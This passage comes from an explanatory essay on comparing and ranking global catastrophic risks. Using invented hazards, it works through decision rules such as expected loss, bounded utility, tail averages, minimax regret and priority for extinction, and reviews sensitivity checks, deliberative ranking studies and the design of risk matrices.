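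Weitzman had answered an earlier version of this critique. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he wrote that he cared more about the basic ideas than their mathematical form, and Weitzman (2011) repeated this. He pointed out that Nordhaus used the same kind of welfare function in his own models. If that function gives absurd results in extreme cases, the models' reassuring results may also depend on an arbitrary choice. Many different curves fit the damage from mild warming, for example, but they differ enormously at high temperatures.

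Nordhaus seems right that the theorem doesn't justify unlimited spending, and Weitzman that removing the infinity doesn't make the answer reliable. Nordhaus's earthquake example suggests a practical test, which is to move the cut-off and see whether the decision changes. For the four hazards, the test gives these expected losses in millions of lives, counting only outcomes up to a given death toll:

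| Outcomes included | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 100 million deaths | 1 | 0 | 0.36 | 0 |
| up to 1 billion | 1 | 10 | 0.36 | 0 |
| up to 5 billion | 1 | 10 | 0.36 | 1 |
| all, with F at zero | 1 | 10 | 6.76 | 5 |
| all, with F at 8 billion | 1 | 10 | 13.2 | 9 |

The order changes almost every time. An analyst who stopped at 5 billion deaths, perhaps because anything worse seemed too speculative, would rank R last.

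### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

Even with perfect probabilities, expected value can lead to conclusions few people accept. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a 99.9% chance of ten years, then for a 99.8% chance of 100 years, and so on. Each swap multiplies the years by ten and lowers the probability by 0.1% of its current value. Every swap looks like a good deal, but after 50,000 of them the person has less than one chance in 10²¹ of surviving the night.

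Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory for ranking such gambles has at least one of three unattractive features:

- It is reckless, which means that it favours giving up any certain benefit for an arbitrarily small chance of a large enough one.
- It is timid, which means that at some point no increase in a benefit, however large, makes up for a tiny fall in its probability.
- It breaks transitivity, so that every swap can be an improvement without the last ticket being better than the first.

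The same problem arises for losses. A reckless official would accept the certain death of a million people to avoid a one-in-10²¹ chance of a large enough loss, and F can reach that size even though a death toll can't.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) accepts the reckless answer. In its main example, a donor can spend $2,000 on mosquito nets that are certain to save one life, or on research with a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value favours the research as long as the chance isn't zero. Wilkinson admits this is counterintuitive, but he doesn't trust people's intuitions about small probabilities. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict when fingerprint evidence had a 1 in 100 chance of being a false match as when the chance was 1 in 1,000,000.

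His main arguments don't assume expected value theory. People who reject the reckless answer have to turn down attractive trades like the devil's early offers, and their rankings have to depend on remote events that no choice can affect, such as events in ancient Egypt.

The dependence on Egypt is easiest to see with bounded utility, the best-known alternative, which limits how good or bad an outcome can count as being. If the limit applies to the world's whole history, the importance of preventing a death depends on how close history already is to the limit. A health ministry would then need facts about ancient Egypt to judge how much preventing a death matters, and it is hard to see why it should.

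Bounded utility fits standard decision theory, keeps the ranking transitive and prevents a large enough F from determining every decision. It also fits Nordhaus's view that the ruin of a society is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. If F is 10¹⁶ and no outcome can count as a loss of more than *B* lives, R ranks above Q when *B* is over 12.05 billion, and S ranks above Q when *B* is over 18 billion. Each threshold is the break-even value of F plus the 8 billion people who die, so someone who is unsure about F will probably find *B* just as hard to choose.

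A limit on losses also has a drawback. If *B* is 20 billion, an official who applies the limit should prefer a 0.99% chance of losing 10¹⁶ lives to a 1% chance of losing 20 billion. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on badness, because an additional year of suffering doesn't seem to matter less when there has already been a lot of it. But they also find serious problems with recklessness, including that it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any certain finite benefit.

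The dispute is still open. Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, argues that some objections to moderate views apply only to the less plausible ones, and that the others are also problems for fanatical views. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, concludes that a rational person may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, but not the most uncompromising version of either side.

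Most decisions about R and S don't require an answer. R has a 0.08% chance of causing extinction, about 1 in 1,250, and people routinely insure against less likely dangers. The problem arises when someone claims a large share of the budget to prevent a danger with a one-in-a-trillion chance.

### Ignoring improbable outcomes

A simpler way to avoid recklessness is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some threshold, say 0.1%. This removes R's extinction outcome (0.08%) and both of S's outcomes (0.05% each). Q then has 10 million expected deaths, P has 1 million, R has 0.36 million and S has none.

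But if the table has one row for extinction from R or S, that row's probability is 0.13%, so it counts again. It has 10.4 million expected deaths, more than Q, although the danger hasn't changed. Lengthening the period has a similar effect, since R's chance of causing extinction is about 0.16% over two periods. Beckstead and Thomas make the general objection that any outcome can be split into slightly different versions, each too unlikely to count.

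They suggest a repair called tail discounting, which ignores a fixed share of the best and worst cases, except to break ties. Splitting an outcome then makes no difference. However, the share has to be taken from all the hazards combined. If an analyst ignores the worst 0.1% of cases for each hazard separately, extinction drops out of the comparison again. Combining the hazards leaves 0.03 percentage points of the 0.13% risk, so more than three quarters of it is still ignored.

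Ignoring small *changes* in probability is also a mistake when many people contribute to one project. The $10 billion project against R lowers the chance of extinction by 0.008 percentage points, so a donor who gives $1,000 lowers it by about 8 in a trillion. If ten million donors each ignored such a small change, nobody would fund the project, even if they all thought it was well worth $10 billion.

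### Averaging the worst cases

Another approach is to look only at the tail. A tail average, which people in finance call expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 1%. For the four hazards, the averages in millions of deaths are:

| Cases included | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1 | 10 | 6.76 | 5 |
| worst 2% | 5 | 500 | 338 | 250 |
| worst 1% | 5 | 500 | 676 | 500 |
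| worst 0.1% | 5 | 500 | 6,410 | 5,000 |

Q leads in the worst 2% of cases and R in the worst 1%. Their order changes at about 1.35%, and nothing about the hazards makes 1% a better cutoff than 2%. In the worst 0.1%, both R and S are far above Q. In the worst 0.01%, R and S tie at 8 billion deaths, although R is more likely to cause extinction.

A tail average makes sense when the share of worst cases it covers has a practical meaning. A government that wants food reserves to be adequate in all but the worst 1% of cases can use it to see how large the shortfall would be, on average, in that 1%. It is less suitable for choosing what to prevent, because it ignores everything outside the chosen share. It also doesn't avoid the problem of heavy tails, because if the mean loss is infinite, every tail average is too.

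### Choosing from ranges

The rules above need a probability for each outcome, or at least a good idea of the worst few percent. Sometimes experts can give only a range. Suppose S has a chance of anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, and the chance that R kills everyone once it occurs is anywhere from 1% to 30%. A government can buy one of the four projects described earlier, which would avert these numbers of expected deaths, with F at zero:

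| Project against | Low estimate | Original estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Q | 1 million | 1 million | 1 million |
| R | 104,000 | 676,000 | 1.95 million |
| S | 100,000 | 1 million | 10 million |

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, requires only the possible results of each choice. Regret is the difference between the result of a choice and the best result available in the same circumstances. If the government picks Q's project and the high estimate for S is true, it averts 1 million expected deaths when it could have averted 10 million, so its regret is 9 million. The rule is to choose the project with the smallest maximum regret. That is S's project, at 1.85 million, compared with 9 million for Q, 9.5 million for P and 9.9 million for R.

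The result depends on the ends of the ranges, which are often the least reliable numbers. If the highest plausible chance for S were 0.1% instead of 1%, R's project would come first. The rule can also cause a rank reversal. R's project comes last when all four are available, but first if S's project drops out.

In robust decision making, which researchers at RAND developed for long-term policy, analysts prefer a plan that does acceptably well under most combinations of assumptions to one that is best under a single estimate. They test each plan against many combinations, look for the conditions in which it fails, and try to improve it. If the government wants to avert at least 500,000 expected deaths whichever estimate is correct, the projects against P and Q pass, and those against R and S fail at their low estimates.

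With the same table, minimax regret favours S's project, while this version of robust decision making favours P's or Q's. Robust decision making can easily favour familiar dangers, because the benefits of reducing them are more certain. A government mainly worried about extinction would need to include it in the definition of an acceptable result. For example, it could require the total chance of extinction to fall from 0.13% to 0.1%. Even at the original estimates, all four projects together would lower it only to about 0.11%, so none of the plans would pass, and the analysts would learn that the government needs better projects.

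The method is most useful when a plan can change as people learn more. For example, a government could build a small vaccine plant now and expand it if a new pathogen appears. The method is less useful for a danger that gives no warning and leaves no chance to revise the plan.

### Absolute priority for avoiding extinction

The lexicographic rule described earlier gives absolute priority to avoiding extinction. It ranks R first among the hazards and needs no value for F. Among the projects, it ranks S's project first, because that project lowers the chance of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, while R's lowers it by 0.008.

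If F is enormous, absolute priority nearly always gives the same answer as expected value. With F at 10¹⁶, a one-in-a-billion difference in the chance of extinction is worth 10 million lives, equal to Q's total expected deaths. The rule can therefore be a reasonable shortcut for someone who already accepts such a large F and has fairly good estimates.

Applied strictly, the rule gives the same result as in Nordhaus's asteroid example, where society spends $10 trillion to remove a negligible chance of ruin. Almost every policy has some effect on the chance of extinction, even if only by making a country slightly richer or its politics slightly calmer. Exact ties would almost never occur, so the millions of deaths from P and Q would almost never affect a decision. Officials considering a malaria programme would have to argue about whether it raises or lowers the chance of extinction by one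 in a quadrillion.

A limit on the probability of extinction is more workable. The government first meets the limit and then spends the rest of its money on whatever does the most good. If the limit were 0.12%, S's project alone would meet it. The government would still have to justify the limit, and once it met the limit, it would have no reason to lower the probability a little further, even if that were cheap.

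### Matching the rule to the decision

The choice of rule should depend on how good the probabilities are and what the ranking is for:

| Probabilities | Purpose | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| fairly reliable for every outcome | choosing what to prevent | expected loss, with a stated F |
| good for ordinary events, poor for the tail | choosing what to prevent | expected loss, with several tail models and cut-offs |
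| fairly reliable down to the chosen share | setting the size of reserves | tail average |
| only ranges, with defensible ends | a single choice that is hard to reverse | minimax regret |
| many disputed assumptions | a plan that can change later | robust decision making |
| only a rough order for extinction | drawing up a shortlist for study | priority for extinction |
| tiny, and dependent on one untested argument | dividing a large budget | expected loss, with a limit on what one such estimate can claim |

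The limit in the last row is a practical form of bounded utility. A foundation might spend at most 2% of its budget on any danger whose probability rests on one unchecked argument, and raise the limit if the argument holds up under criticism. Such a limit is hard to defend as a theory of value, but it keeps the foundation from spending most of its budget on a danger just because someone gave it the largest estimate.

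For the invented hazards, whose probabilities are exact, expected loss is the best rule for deciding what to prevent. A government could still use a tail average that excludes R's extinction outcome to decide how much food to store.

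## Checking and presenting the ranking

A ranking depends on guesses about probabilities and choices about values, so the people who make it should test how much the order changes with different guesses and choices. Checks that take minutes often show that only a few pairs of risks need checks that take months.

### Risks that are worse on every criterion

One risk dominates another when it is at least as bad on every criterion and worse on at least one. No set of positive weights can reverse the order of two such risks. On expected deaths and the probability of extinction, R dominates S, and Q, R and S all dominate P. So only Q's position relative to R and S depended on the weights.

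The same check narrows the choice of projects. Per $1 billion, S's project averts more expected deaths than R's and lowers the chance of extinction by more. Q's project averts the fewest expected deaths of the four and doesn't lower the chance of extinction. If a funder can pay for part of a project, the next dollar should go to either P or S, and the funder only needs to decide whether F is above 2.5 billion lives.

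Broad categories can create or remove dominance. For example, P appeared to dominate the other three hazards when all four shared the top severity category. The dominance check should therefore use the original figures where they exist. Counting the same harm twice or renumbering the categories of an ordinal scale doesn't change which hazards dominate.

Dominance becomes rarer as criteria are added. If two risks' scores on different criteria were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one risk dominates the other would be one in two with two criteria, but one in 64 with seven, the number of impact dimensions in the UK register. Uncertainty about the scores also weakens the check. For example, if S's chance of occurring could be anywhere from 0.01% to 1%, R dominates S when the true chance is below about 0.135%, and S dominates R when it is above 0.16%.

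### Varying the scores and weights together

When dominance can't settle which of two risks ranks higher, analysts can try many combinations of scores and weights. Risto Lahdelma and two colleagues introduced a way to do this in 1998, called stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis. A computer draws each uncertain score and weight at random from its plausible range and ranks the risks. It repeats this thousands of times and reports how often each risk takes each place.

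Nine combinations are enough for a version that readers can check by hand. Suppose F could be zero, 8 billion or 40 billion lives, and S's chance of occurring could be 0.01%, 0.1% or 1%. If everything else stays fixed, ranking the hazards by expected loss gives:

| Hazard | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| R | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| S | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

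R comes first most often and is never last, but if the three possible chances for S are equally likely, S has the largest average loss whichever value of F is right. With F at zero, for example, the averages are 18.5 million lives for S, 10 million for Q and 6.76 million for R. A count of first places ignores the size of each lead, and when S comes first, its expected loss is at least five times that of the next hazard.

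As with the Dutch test of several sets of weights, the counts also depend on what the analyst chooses to try. With S back at its original chance, only Q or R can come first, and these are three ways to express not knowing how much extinction matters:

| What the analyst draws | Q first | R first |
|---|---|---|
| weight on extinction, evenly from 0 to 100% | 26.5% | 73.5% |
| F, evenly from 0 to 10 billion | 40.5% | 59.5% |
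| F, evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 billion to 10¹⁶ | 8.7% | 91.3% |

"R came first in 91% of draws" doesn't mean that R has a 91% chance of being the worst hazard, because drawing F at random doesn't turn a disagreement about values into a probability. It is better to vary only the uncertain facts at random and report the results separately for several values of F. The method can also give the average weights among the draws in which a risk comes first, which show readers what they would have to value to rank that risk first.

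Numbers that depend on the same thing should vary together. If R and S both come from one technology, a draw in which that technology develops quickly should raise the chance of both. Independent draws would change the order of R and S more often than is plausible.

### Whether more research could change the choice

If the order remains uncertain, a government can act now or pay for research first. Suppose it can buy only one project, F is zero, and S's three possible chances are equally likely. Depending on the true chance, S's project would avert 100,000, 1 million or 10 million expected deaths, an average of 3.7 million. Q's project would avert 1 million. Without research, the government should choose S's project. If it could learn S's true chance first, it would choose Q's project in the lowest case, and the average would rise to 4 million. Perfect information about S would therefore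 avert another 300,000 expected deaths.

Research that can't change the choice is worth nothing by this measure. For example, if P's project would avert between 400,000 and 600,000 expected deaths, finding the exact number wouldn't help if another project is better anywhere in that range.

Barrett (2017), in *Value of GCR Information*, expresses the value of research in dollars without putting a price on a life. (This is the Barrett who wrote about cost-effectiveness with Baum.) The idea is that research is worth paying for as long as the research and the measure chosen afterwards together reduce at least as much risk per dollar as the best measure would have without research. The most that anyone should pay is:

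value of research = cost of the best measure before research × (risk reduction after research ÷ risk reduction before) − cost of the best measure after research

Suppose the best known measure costs $10 billion and lowers the yearly chance of a catastrophe by 10 in a million, and research would reveal another $10 billion measure that lowers it by 13 in a million. The research is worth up to $3 billion, because at that price the government would pay $13 billion in total for a reduction of 13 in a million, which is still $1 billion for each one-in-a-million reduction. Nobody knows in advance what the research will find, so Barrett averages the research's value over 10,000 simulated sets of facts.

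Barrett's example covers asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. The yearly chance of a catastrophe from visible asteroids that astronomers haven't yet found is about 1 in 2 million. For dark comets, which are much harder to see, it could be from zero to about 1 in 75,000, and both impact figures could be off by a further factor of two. For nuclear war, the yearly chance ranges from zero to 1 in 1,000, with 1 in 10,000 the most likely value.

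There are two possible measures. Tracking and deflecting asteroids would cost $7.5 billion over 30 years and remove 10% to 90% of the risk from visible objects, but would do nothing about dark comets or nuclear war. Storing a year's food for 7 billion people, at $0.70 per person per day, would cost $1.8 trillion and remove 10% to 90% of all three risks. The reductions below are in the yearly chance of catastrophe per $1 billion, in chances per billion:

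| Nuclear war in the analysis? | Reduction from deflection | Reduction from food | Chance that deflection is the better buy | Value of perfect information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 40 | 100 | 20% | $2 billion |
| no | 40 | 2 | 99.9% | $400 million |

An agency responsible only for impacts would choose deflection, while one that also counted nuclear war would choose food. Which hazards are included therefore matters more here than any uncertainty about asteroids. If nuclear war is included, food does better on average, but there is a one in five chance that deflection is better, so research is worth as much as $2 billion. That is about a quarter of the cost of deflection but only about a thousandth of the cost of the food.

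The $400 million is harder to interpret because research would change the choice in only about one simulation in a thousand. Barrett's formula can give research a positive value even when the best measure is likely to stay the same, which probably explains much of the figure. A funder who cares only about choosing the right measure should expect a smaller value.

Barrett presents the inputs as notional. They leave out later sky surveys, which have often lowered estimates of impact risk. As in the paper with Baum, Barrett treats all global catastrophes as equally severe. Both dollar figures are upper limits, because real research never removes all uncertainty.

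### The EPA's comparison of 31 problems

All of these checks start from the table's own criteria. People can also rank whole risks by discussing them, then compare that ranking with the table's. If the two disagree, either the table has left out something people care about or they have overlooked something in the table.

*Unfinished Business*, which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published in 1987, is a well-known early attempt to rank very different risks by expert discussion. Morgenstern (1987), the EPA's director of policy analysis, describes the project in *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency*. About 75 managers and experts spent nine months comparing 31 environmental problems. Four groups each ranked the problems on one type of risk, and the agency never added the four rankings together. The four types were cancer, other harm to health, damage to ecosystems,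 and "welfare" effects such as poor visibility and damaged materials.

No problem ranked high on all four types of risk, so none dominated all the others. Indoor radon ranked high on both types of health risk and low on the other two types, while global warming ranked the opposite way. But some problems could be compared without weights. Problems related to groundwater, including hazardous waste sites, consistently ranked medium or low, so any problem that ranked at least medium on all four types was at least as serious, as measured by these broad categories.

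The agency's spending didn't match the rankings. It put a lot of effort into hazardous waste sites and little into indoor radon, global warming or the loss of the ozone layer. Its priorities were closer to those of the public, who ranked chemical waste near the top in polls and indoor air pollution and global warming near the bottom.

This didn't prove waste, because the experts ranked the risks that remained under existing controls. A problem such as industrial water pollution could rank low because the agency had spent so much on it. The experts also ignored how easy each risk was to reduce. Morgenstern suspected that the first dollars spent on a large, neglected risk would do more good than extra dollars spent on a small one that already received plenty of money, but the study hadn't tested this.

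The experts relied on judgement more than they had expected to. They had good data on about 30 hazardous air pollutants, but hundreds or thousands of other chemicals might belong in the same category, and the 30 could be the worst of them or a small sample. The 31 problems also overlapped. Chemicals leaking from a waste site into drinking water could count as a waste problem, a water problem or both. The agency's administrator later asked the EPA Science Advisory Board to review the comparison and compare the risks again with newer data, which led to the board's *Reducing Risk* (1990).

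### The Carnegie Mellon method

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University developed a more systematic procedure, the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks. In a typical workshop:

1. Participants read a short summary of each risk. All the summaries have the same format and cover the same criteria, such as average deaths per year, the most deaths in one event, and how well scientists understand the risk.
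2. Each participant ranks the whole risks from most to least worrying.
3. Each participant ranks the criteria by importance, and the organisers calculate the order of risks that this implies.
4. Participants look for differences between the two orders and revise their own if they want to.
5. The group discusses the risks and agrees on a joint ranking.
6. Each participant makes a final private ranking, which may differ from the group's.

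Suppose an official puts R above Q in step 2 but has stated weights that imply an F of 1 billion lives. The table then gives R an expected loss of about 7.6 million lives and Q 10 million. The official may have overlooked Q's larger number of expected deaths, or may think extinction is worse than the weights suggest. The method shows that the ranking and the weights conflict, but not which one is wrong.

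Morgan, DeKay and colleagues (2001), in *A Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks (II)*, tested the method with 218 risk managers, who ranked health and safety risks to students at a fictitious school. For both individuals and groups, rankings of the risks as wholes were reasonably consistent with rankings calculated from criteria. Participants often agreed on the order of the risks even when they disagreed about which criteria mattered most. The average correlation between two participants' rankings rose from 0.59 at the start to 0.86 at the end. Consistency and agreement were lower for a set of high-variance risks, which is discouraging for comparisons of catastrophic risks.

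In 2012, 26 members of the public in Pittsburgh and Santa Monica used the method to rank ten threats to the United States. They met in three groups for five or six hours and read summaries covering 17 criteria. On average, they ranked pandemic influenza first, followed by hurricanes and earthquakes, and put anthrax attacks and cyber attacks last. The three groups' joint rankings were fairly similar, with pairwise correlations between 0.78 and 0.88. Agreement between individuals rose in every group, although the rise in one group was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

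Agreement could increase because participants learn or because they feel social pressure. Participants said they had known little about the risks beforehand, had learned from every stage, and had felt free to disagree. Still, their final rankings were closer to the group's ranking than to their own first ones. They also reported that the ranking calculated from their criteria had influenced them more than the group's ranking or their own first one. A final ranking that matches the calculated one is therefore weak evidence that the calculated one is right. The initial rankings are a more independent check because participants make them before seeing any calculation.

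Even the participants' own rankings depend on the same summaries as the table. If a summary gives a death toll that is ten times too low, that risk will probably rank too low in both.

The method can do little for an event that nobody has experienced, such as a nuclear attack by terrorists. The three groups ranked it third, first and sixth, and individual rankings were spread out with no clear peak. Some participants argued that terrorists had never used a nuclear weapon, others that weapons always spread in the end. The threat had the widest range of estimates of all ten in the summary, so more careful reading couldn't have settled the argument. For human extinction, there isn't even a smaller event of the same kind to learn from. People can use the method to work out how much they care about extinction, but their agreement is almost no evidence of how likely it is.

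A ranking also doesn't show how far apart the risks are. *Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks*, which describes how the US Department of Homeland Security compared cross-border threats, raises this problem.

### How people read a risk matrix

A misleading display can make readers misunderstand even a sound ranking. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, tested this in two online experiments with British adults. The experiments used the UK register's likelihood bands and showed each participant one or two invented flood risks. Some questions only required reading a risk's position, while 18 harder ones required comparisons, such as judging which risk's likelihood had fallen by the larger amount.

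The harder questions show who is treating every step on the scale as equal. Lowering one risk from 25% to 5% and another from 1% to 0.2% are both one step on the UK scale, but the first reduces the probability by 20 percentage points and the second by only 0.8.

In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw either a short text or one of three matrices: a standard one with rectangular cells, one with square cells, or one whose cells grew larger towards the corner for severe and likely risks. Most could read off a risk's position, but on average every group answered fewer than half of the harder questions correctly. People who saw the standard or square matrix did not do reliably better than those who read the text. Those who saw the matrix with growing cells did slightly better than the text group, with an average of 7.75 correct answers out of 18 compared with 7.21.

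The second experiment, with 1,273 people, also varied the numbers on the scales. Some participants saw the categories numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. Everyone was free to use the same fact, that each category was five times the one before, because the instructions stated it. Sutherland and colleagues also put the explanation of the categories either in a separate key or directly on the axes (or in the sentences, for the text). These are the average scores out of 18:

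| Numbers | Explanation | Standard matrix | Growing cells | Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | separate key | 7.6 | 7.4 | 7.2 |
| 1 to 5 | built in | 7.8 | 8.4 | 7.1 |
| 1 to 625 | separate key | 10.3 | 10.1 | 10.9 |
| 1 to 625 | built in | 10.9 | 11.1 | 9.2 |

Changing the numbers helped far more than changing the shape of the cells, raising the average from 7.6 to 10.4. The improvement remained when Sutherland and colleagues removed the questions that people could answer by reading a ratio off the scale. Even plain text with the larger numbers did better than every matrix numbered 1 to 5. Including the explanation seemed to help slightly with matrices, but it made the text longer and harder to use. Participants who hadn't used the new numbers tended to prefer the familiar ones, so a government that asked readers which design they liked might keep the worse one.

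The UK government could easily label its fivefold likelihood scale this way, but such labels would be harder to justify for its combined impact score. In the experiment, each impact category was assumed to be five times as bad as the one before. Nobody has shown that this is true of the register, and a label of 625 would hide the fact that the register's top impact category has no upper limit.

The participants were mostly new to risk matrices, and each saw at most two risks at a time. Officials reading a grid of 95 risks may make different mistakes. Sutherland and colleagues didn't test colours, which mark the risks to worry about in most matrices.

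### Plots, curves and areas

A labelled logarithmic plot keeps the two axes of a matrix but removes the cells. Each outcome is a point, with its probability on one axis and its deaths on the other, and equal distances along an axis multiply the value by the same amount. Outcomes with the same expected deaths lie on a diagonal line, so a few labelled diagonals let readers compare the expected deaths of different points. R has two outcomes, so it appears as two points. Horizontal and vertical bars through a point can show the uncertainty in its two values.

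Many people misread graphs with two logarithmic axes. Sutherland and colleagues cite a survey of professional ecologists in which 56% interpreted them correctly, compared with 93% for ordinary graphs. Labeling the axes with actual values, such as "1 million" and "10 million", is better than using exponents, and unevenly spaced marks between the labels show that the scale isn't linear.

An exceedance curve shows the chance of more than a given number of deaths. Here are some points on the curves for the four hazards:

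| Deaths | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| more than 1 million | 20% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| more than 10 million | 0 | 2% | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| more than 100 million | 0 | 2% | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| more than 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0.08% | 0.1% |
| more than 5 billion | 0 | 0 | 0.08% | 0.05% |

The hazard most likely to exceed a given death toll depends on the toll, and each of the four comes first for at least one of these tolls. The curves for R and S also cross, although R dominates S on expected deaths and extinction. S is more likely to kill at least 2 billion people, so someone who thinks civilisation would never recover from that could reasonably rank S above R. A table with only expected deaths and extinction would not show this reason.

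Barrett recommends these curves partly because they show what a policy does. Deflecting an asteroid moves the curve down by making an impact less likely, and storing food moves it left by making an impact less deadly. Lines for the 5th and 95th percentiles can show the uncertainty around the average. The area under the curve equals the expected deaths on ordinary axes but not on logarithmic ones, where the low, short stretch at the far right of R's curve contains most of R's expected deaths.

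An area chart draws each outcome as a rectangle whose width is its probability and whose height is its death toll, so the area is the expected deaths. This works for hazards of similar size. But if the rectangle for extinction is 16 centimetres high, P's is a tenth of a millimetre high and looks like a line. People also compare areas less accurately than positions along a common scale, as the statisticians William Cleveland and Robert McGill found in experiments published in 1984.

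For global catastrophes, exceedance curves probably give the fullest picture, since they show mild and extreme outcomes separately and require no assumption about F. But they take practice to read, and 95 of them wouldn't fit on one page. A government could publish a logarithmic plot of all its risks as an overview, plus an exceedance curve for each of the largest risks.

### What a published comparison should disclose

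The Health Council of the Netherlands' *Risk is more than just a number* (1996) describes a proposal to score environmental problems from 0 to 5 on several criteria and add the scores. It warns that such a scale is useful only if people agree on the criteria, on how to score each one and on how to combine the scores. Readers can't agree or disagree with choices they can't see, so a published comparison should include:

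- the decision it is for, and which risks it leaves out and why
- every scenario, with its own probability, time period and geographical area
- the original estimates and their ranges, not only the scores, and whether each central figure is an average or a midpoint
- the definition of each criterion and the boundaries of each category
- the weights, the range each weight refers to, and the trade-offs they imply, including the value of F
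- the exact formula for combining the scores
- how the ranking changes under other plausible scores, weights and values of F

If people rather than a formula produced the ranking, the list should also cover who they were, what they read and where they disagreed. Morgan, Dekay and Fischbeck argue in *Continued Development of Methods for Characterizing and Ranking Health, Safety, and Environmental* (2000) that decision-makers need a "thick description" of this kind, because a bare ranking doesn't show which risks the participants found difficult.

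A government with secret estimates can't publish all of this, but it can publish the formula and a worked example with invented numbers. Before publishing, the makers of a table can ask someone who had no part in the work to reproduce the ranking from the material.
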